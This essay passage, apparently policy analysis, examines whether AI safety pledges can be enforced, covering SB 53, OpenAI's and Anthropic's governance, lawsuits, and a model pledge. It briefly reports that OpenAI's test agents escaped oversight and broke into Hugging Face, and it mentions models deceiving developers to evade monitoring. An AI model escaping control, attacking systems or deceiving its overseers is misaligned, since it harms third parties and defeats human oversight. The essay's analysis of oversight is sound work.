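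OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with Critical abilities is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which the company says also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. California may therefore be unable to enforce this promise, which OpenAI came under pressure to keep in the summer of 2026. A court might disagree, since OpenAI also says the two documents together describe its practices. But any developer could likewise put cautious wording in the binding document and more ambitious promises elsewhere.

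### Two allegations from a watchdog

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

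In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, which is easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It then released preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

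OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

OpenAI's framework states that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires companies to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of any such assessment, and if it made none, it appears to have departed from its framework. It could argue that assigning a tier was not "appropriate and practicable", or that it assigned tiers without having promised to publish them. Neither argument fully answers the allegation, though OpenAI may have published enough under other headings to satisfy a court. If a court found one violation per release, the maximum penalty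 would be $3m.

### What the law missed in its first year

SB 53 did not cover the most serious known incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Companies mainly have to report incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

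OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models that are still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then OpenAI was paying for extra monitoring of its own training, so a law that made its competitors do the same would remove a disadvantage. That self-interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

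There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 changes what developers do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Developers design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the report still treats basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

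The public may not learn much from the state's own reports either. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only combined, anonymous information, so readers will probably not be able to tell which company had an incident.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

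New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed both provisions and brought the law close to California's (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). New York will be stricter in some respects, because developers will have 72 hours to report most serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will be able to write further rules. But the amendments removed the law's own whistleblower protections.

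Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that does require yearly independent third-party compliance audits, according to KPMG. These audits could make a breach much easier to find if auditors examine what a developer did and not just whether it has a procedure. In the chemical industry, audits of management systems had no discernible effect on emissions.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As in California, a signatory writes its own safety framework, but it can't escape the legal duty by weakening that framework. Companies that don't sign have the same duty and must show compliance another way.

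| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

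A developer with yearly revenue of $20bn could face a European fine of up to $600m, which is large enough to affect a decision about whether to delay a release. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But it would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, because departing from the voluntary code is not in itself an offence.

The American laws may not last in their present form. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The contract exception could matter if a government customer demanded that a developer set aside part of its framework.

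### Two lawsuits over dangerous models

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). They asked the court to use California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, to halt development of the most advanced models. They alleged that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. By the next day, no court had ruled on the allegations and no company had filed a response (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)).

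The opening argument of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the companies' warnings, not their safety pledges. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which says a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

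An executive who warns that a product is dangerous has not promised to stop building it. The suit is therefore a weak test of whether courts will enforce AI pledges, though it may show whether they will restrain development even when a company has made no pledge. A win for the plaintiffs could also discourage companies from speaking openly about the dangers they see. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which may be hard for groups worried mainly about future catastrophes.

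California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI a few days later. His case is closer to those American regulators bring over broken privacy promises, because it concerns what the company told the public. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only when Hugging Face told it.

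These are also allegations. They followed an August letter in which state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection law and asked it to preserve documents.

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition law and a law on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The older laws give him stronger remedies. Under them, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which could total a large sum if a court counted each misled customer as a violation. A developer can therefore face legal consequences for a safety claim that is not in its official framework.

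### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a business that the non-profit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors.

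Bonta announced that day that California had secured commitments to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and keep OpenAI in the state (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out similar terms in more detail. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance those interests against the company's public benefit.

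The foundation's safety committee can order precautions or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and the foundation had a year to ensure that at least one other of its directors did not either. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

That overlap is a weakness because the people who approve the company's plans are mostly the ones who are supposed to judge them from outside. The foundation also has the mixed motives of any charity that owns a large stake in a company. The safety-only rule is meant to keep financial interests out of these decisions, but it works only if someone can enforce it.

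The attorneys general are the most likely enforcers. They can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose or OpenAI breaks the terms it accepted. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors and, as a large shareholder, sue them for neglecting the company's public purpose. Members of the public can do neither. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to stop the restructuring, but a federal judge refused in March 2025 to block it before trial, and the suit has not undone it.

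The foundation would also have a large influence on any change to the structure, since it appoints the board that must propose changes to the company's charter. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. This gives her time to object or sue, but it is weaker than requiring her consent. Foundation directors who came to favour a looser arrangement could therefore propose one, as the Reuters trustees did when they waived their ownership limit.

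Bonta's new lawsuit names both the foundation and the company as defendants. If his allegations are true, the foundation's oversight did not prevent reckless testing within nine months of the restructuring. The safety committee's best-known power is to stop a release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, so they have less to gain from a profitable release than OpenAI's foundation does. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows that the seven co-founders also have control. Through their own company, they hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything except the directors the trust elects, Fortune reported that month.

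This arrangement protects the company from the kind of pressure Etsy faced after it went public. Investors who think a safety precaution is too expensive can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders or replace the directors the trust has chosen. The precaution still depends on the founders and trustees wanting to keep it, and ordinary shareholders who think Anthropic is too careless won't be able to outvote them either.

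The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the special share lets them do so without losing control. Giving away the equity should weaken their financial motive to break a promise, but it would also leave them with little of their own money at risk if they ran the company badly. Their special vote ends if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

When Anthropic first described the trust, it said the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. It gave no such right to customers or the public. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its larger shareholders have the usual limited right to sue over its stated purpose.

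Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The 2026 filing confirms that those powers have no end date but can be amended. If the founders' share counts in such a vote, outside investors could not weaken the trust alone, but might be able to with the founders' support. Dropping the company's public benefit status would normally need both a board proposal and a shareholder vote, which gives the trust's directors a way to block it.

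The trustees have less direct power over Anthropic's safety policy, which the board can change after consulting them. Trustees who disagree with a change can choose different directors, but this may take too long to stop a particular release. They have a more immediate say over the Risk Reports that need their approval.

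## Drafting an AI safety pledge that would hold

Anthropic's trustees may not be able to stop a particular release, and California can penalise a developer only after it has broken its own rules. A drafter who wants to keep untested models from the public therefore has to put more into the pledge itself. Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, promises, "We will not release a model until its safeguards have passed outside testing."

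AI developers have already come close to promising this. In September 2026 six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, with no announced enforcement mechanism. In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). But an audit adds little if a developer can fail it and still release the model.

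### Which models, and what counts as a release

Many AI pledges require a developer to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing, the form that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. Anthropic's original policy took this form. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

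Larkfield should choose a trigger that doesn't depend on its own judgment. Cage-free pledges were easy to track partly because they covered all of a company's eggs, and Larkfield can likewise cover every new model and every change that the tester considers substantial. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be simpler but easier to avoid. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a developer can make a model more capable without further training by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

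The pledge also has to define "release". The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a promise about public releases would not have covered them. Larkfield should count any use outside a sealed test environment as a release, including use by its own staff. This makes the promise harder to keep, because Larkfield could no longer use a new model in its everyday research while waiting for the result.

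### Who tests, and what passing means

When chemical makers brought in outside auditors, the auditors checked management systems and had no discernible effect on emissions. Larkfield's testers should instead try to defeat the model's safeguards. The tester should set the tasks and the pass mark in advance, so that neither side can change them after seeing the results. For example, a model might pass if 20 specialists, working 1,000 hours in total, could not get it to help with any step on a confidential list of steps for making a biological weapon. Larkfield should publish every result, including failures, because 320 of the firms with 2020 emissions targets never announced a result.

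*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, examine the whole company and rely less on what it tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Larkfield could therefore promise the second level now, but its certificate would not rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so each certificate needs an expiry date.

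INPO borrows inspectors from other companies in its industry, but Larkfield can't borrow them from its rivals, so it needs a separate organisation to do the testing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern such testers or give them other significant business, that the testers' pay must not depend on their findings, and that the testers must control what they publish. Brundage and colleagues add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

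The tester must also be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework in which a government body would test models but could not block them, and developers could release a model if its tests overran a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the body had enough staff to finish tests on time. Under its pledge, Larkfield cannot release a model without a certificate. If the tester has not decided within 60 days, Larkfield may go to a second tester from a list agreed in advance.

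### How much a breach has to cost

Suppose a new model would add $12bn a year to Larkfield's revenue, but repairing and retesting the model's safeguards would delay its release by three months. Skipping the delay would bring in an extra $3bn. If there is a 50% chance that outsiders detect the breach, prove it and impose the penalty, being caught must cost Larkfield more than $6bn to make the breach unprofitable on average.

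This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If only half the revenue is profit, skipping the delay gains Larkfield $1.5bn and the penalty needs to exceed $3bn. But if a rival used those three months to win customers who never came back, Larkfield could also lose, say, $1bn a year permanently, which is worth $9bn today with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding that to the original $3bn means the penalty would need to exceed $24bn.

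Even the $6bn is far beyond the penalties in AI law and linked bonds.

| Penalty | Size | What it would take to exceed $6bn |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1m per violation | More than 6,000 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones | More than 2,000 violations |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, for a large company | Yearly revenue above $200bn |
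| Bond step-up of 25 basis points for five years | $12.5m on a $1bn bond | More than $480bn of bonds |

Larkfield can't simply promise a customer $6bn. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) gives three conditions for a forfeit a company owes a client: it must be at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure, it must be no more than the money the company can access, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English law has treated such a sum as an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. A customer who lost nothing when Larkfield skipped a test might struggle to justify billions.

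### Filling the gap

Better checks would reduce the loss needed to deter Larkfield from breaking its pledge. With testers on site and employees free to talk to them, the chance that a breach is proved and punished might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the loss needed would fall to about $3.3bn. Larkfield could deposit $1bn with a trustee and write the pledge into its customers' contracts, letting them stop paying for six months if it releases an uncertified model. If those contracts bring in $20bn a year and customers with 30% of that business use the clause, Larkfield would lose another $3bn, for a total of $4bn. With a 0.9 chance of punishment, its expected loss would be $3.6bn, more than the $3bn gain from releasing the model. With a 0.5 chance, the expected loss would be only $2bn, and Larkfield would still gain by releasing it.

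Companies have the most to fear from their trading partners, but customers might not use the clause if no other model were as good. Government buyers could strengthen the clause by requiring audits in their own contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Insurance could add pressure, as it does in nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual insurer through which AI developers would cover one another against catastrophes. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, which would pass some of the risk to investors. The bonds' prices might show how likely investors think a disaster is. If the mutual covered only certified models and large customers required that cover, Larkfield would struggle to sell an uncertified model.

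This is unlikely to happen without a law. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and favours a narrow legal mandate that would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer. Trout's employer is in the AI insurance business and has an interest in the idea.

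Larkfield could also give investors rights, but shareholders may profit from an early release and have little reason to object to one. Certifying its compliance alongside its accounts would be more useful, since a false certificate might bring some of the distrust that follows accounting fraud.

The surest way to fill the gap is to let someone other than the developer control the release. Britain's Takeover Panel found that its power to seek a court order works best before a breach, and recalling a dangerous model may be harder than reopening a closed factory. Larkfield's cloud providers could agree not to run an uncertified model for customers. This would not work for a developer that runs models in its own data centres.

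Special chips might eventually do the same job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that enforces a set of rules for a fixed period and that its owner cannot override. Owners would renew the commitment well before it expired, so everyone else would have warning if they didn't. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer could still move its work to ordinary chips unless the special hardware also kept the model's weights from leaving. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found that how ready today's tools are depends on whether whoever runs the model cooperates.

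### Enforcer, amendments and exceptions

Most people a dangerous model could hurt have no contract with Larkfield. The Bangladesh accord dealt with a similar problem by letting unions take clothing brands to arbitration, and one brand agreed to pay $2m towards factory repairs. Larkfield could sign its pledge with a non-profit that has a duty to protect the public, and let the non-profit ask an arbitrator to stop a release. Larkfield should also pay into a legal fund, since the unions had to rely on lawyers who worked for free. The non-profit should not receive the forfeited deposit, because the money would give it a reason to allege a breach.

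Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without having to give notice, and the soy traders could leave their pact without notice too. Larkfield should be free to strengthen its pledge at once, but should need six months' notice and the non-profit's consent to weaken it. A weaker version should not apply to any model already in training. Otherwise Larkfield could weaken the pledge for a model that had become expensive to hold back.

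The Takeover Code excuses a bidder only if the Panel agrees that an event outside the bidder's control has made compliance impossible. Larkfield needs a slightly wider exception, because a security flaw may require a fix within hours. A clause that let Larkfield skip testing whenever a competitor did would be more dangerous, for the same reason as in Harrow's case. Larkfield could instead allow itself a shorter test if the tester confirms that the competitor has skipped testing.

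Together, these choices produce the following pledge:

> Nobody, including Larkfield's own staff, may use a new or substantially changed Larkfield model outside a sealed test environment until the independent tester certifies that its safeguards have passed tests fixed in advance. Larkfield will publish each result within seven days, marked "passed" or "failed". If it breaks this pledge, it will forfeit the $1bn held by its trustee to a charity named in the trust deed, and its customers may stop paying for six months. The non-profit that signs this pledge may ask an arbitrator to stop a release. Larkfield may weaken the pledge only with six months' public notice and the non-profit's consent, and never for a model already in training. It may release an urgent security fix up to 14 days before the fix is tested. If the tester confirms that a competitor has released an equally capable model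 without outside testing, Larkfield may use the tester's 30-day test instead of the full one.

Few developers would sign this pledge on their own. Only three bidders had given binding undertakings in British takeovers by June 2019, and their promises cost less to keep than this one would.

### A race that may have no second place

A paint maker that loses a year's sales can win customers back, but an AI developer might fall behind for good if better models bring in the money and research help needed to build the next ones. Suppose a three-month delay carried a 10% chance of Larkfield falling behind for good, which would destroy $500bn of its value. The expected loss would be $50bn, and with an even chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $100bn, far more than any voluntary deposit is likely to be.

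*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. Each can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions has a probability *r* of losing everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has done better.

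If both skip precautions, they reach the shared prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Both therefore do better by being careful if *s*(1 − *r*) is below 1, or

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a developer that skips precautions can also beat a careful rival to the whole prize. Because of that temptation, caution prevails without any outside pressure only if

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, two competing developers are both better off being cautious once the risk from skipping them exceeds 33%, but caution prevails on its own only when that risk exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, each developer races even though both would gain by slowing down.

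Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The other developer or an outside institution slowed down any developer that broke its promise, but not one that had never promised. This made unsafe conduct rarer in the middle range and still let developers take risks openly when the risk was low enough for speed to be better for both. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was a conditional pledge with a penalty, in which a developer signed, punished cheats and took no precautions against a rival that refused to sign. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

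The model supports joint pledges with penalties, but its assumptions are generous. In the model, a developer can see a rival's breach and punish it by the next round, whereas a skipped test at a real company might stay hidden for months. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the careless developer, so its results understate how much caution the public would want. In an earlier version with more developers, the range of conditions in which developers chose caution on their own disappeared as their number grew.

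### Other ways in which AI is different

An AI disaster could cost more than any developer can pay. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20bn of commercial insurance, and judged in 2025 that a sudden bill of that size would probably bankrupt the smaller start-ups, though not Google or Microsoft. Larkfield's forfeit partly avoids this problem because it falls due when Larkfield skips a test, before anyone is hurt. The forfeit has to match what Larkfield gains by skipping the test, which is much less than the possible harm.

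Safety is also harder to measure than solvent content. A laboratory can show that a tin of paint contains no solvent, but a safety tester can show only that its own specialists failed to get past a model's safeguards. Larkfield could keep its pledge in full and still release a dangerous model. The tester should therefore be free to change its methods as it learns, within rules that Larkfield can't influence.

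Governments may press developers to weaken their limits, as Mato Grosso did with the soy traders and the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A national government has more ways to apply pressure than a state government does, since it may be a developer's customer, regulator and prosecutor at once. When President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' deceptive promises. Larkfield should choose an enforcer that does not depend on government money, though a government can still override a private contract by law.

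The small number of developers may help a pledge hold. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five at the frontier, compared with INPO's 26 members in 2015. The AI developers have the expertise to recognise a suspicious release, and Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage all their reputations. But they can't see into one another's laboratories, and they might make false accusations or agree to ignore each other's lapses. Larkfield's rivals should be able to send their suspicions to the tester, who can investigate without sharing any secrets.

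### Whether only legislation will do

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a voluntary framework can't stop a less careful company from undercutting a careful one. Lawsuits come too late if the harm is irreversible, and insurers struggle to cover true catastrophes. Thomas wants Congress to make every large developer join a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The body could fine developers and suspend models, and rivals could use it to agree on standards without breaking competition law. A government agency would approve its rules.

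Parts of the industry are interested in something similar. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

The evidence from Texas also favours making bonds compulsory, since the worst oil producers would have declined a voluntary one. An outside review reported in Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) found that leading AI companies, left to themselves, have quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

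Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that pledges help prepare for legislation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that they show which practices work before legislators require them. Courts can also look at common industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a widely adopted pledge may affect companies that never signed it. But Wildeford concedes that companies can abandon pledges with few consequences, and that AI may advance too quickly for this gradual approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House agreement a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered.

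A developer that waits for a strong law may wait for years. Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. State lawmakers have acted, but California and New York both weakened their rules before the rules took effect.

Legislation is still the better option where a company that falls behind might never catch up, because only a law can bind a competitor that refuses to sign. Larkfield's pledge can still be useful in the meantime. Larkfield could put the promise in its SB 53 framework, so that California can penalise a breach. It could also promise to keep the pledge until a law requires testing at least as strict. Its published results would show legislators how long the tests take and how often models fail them.
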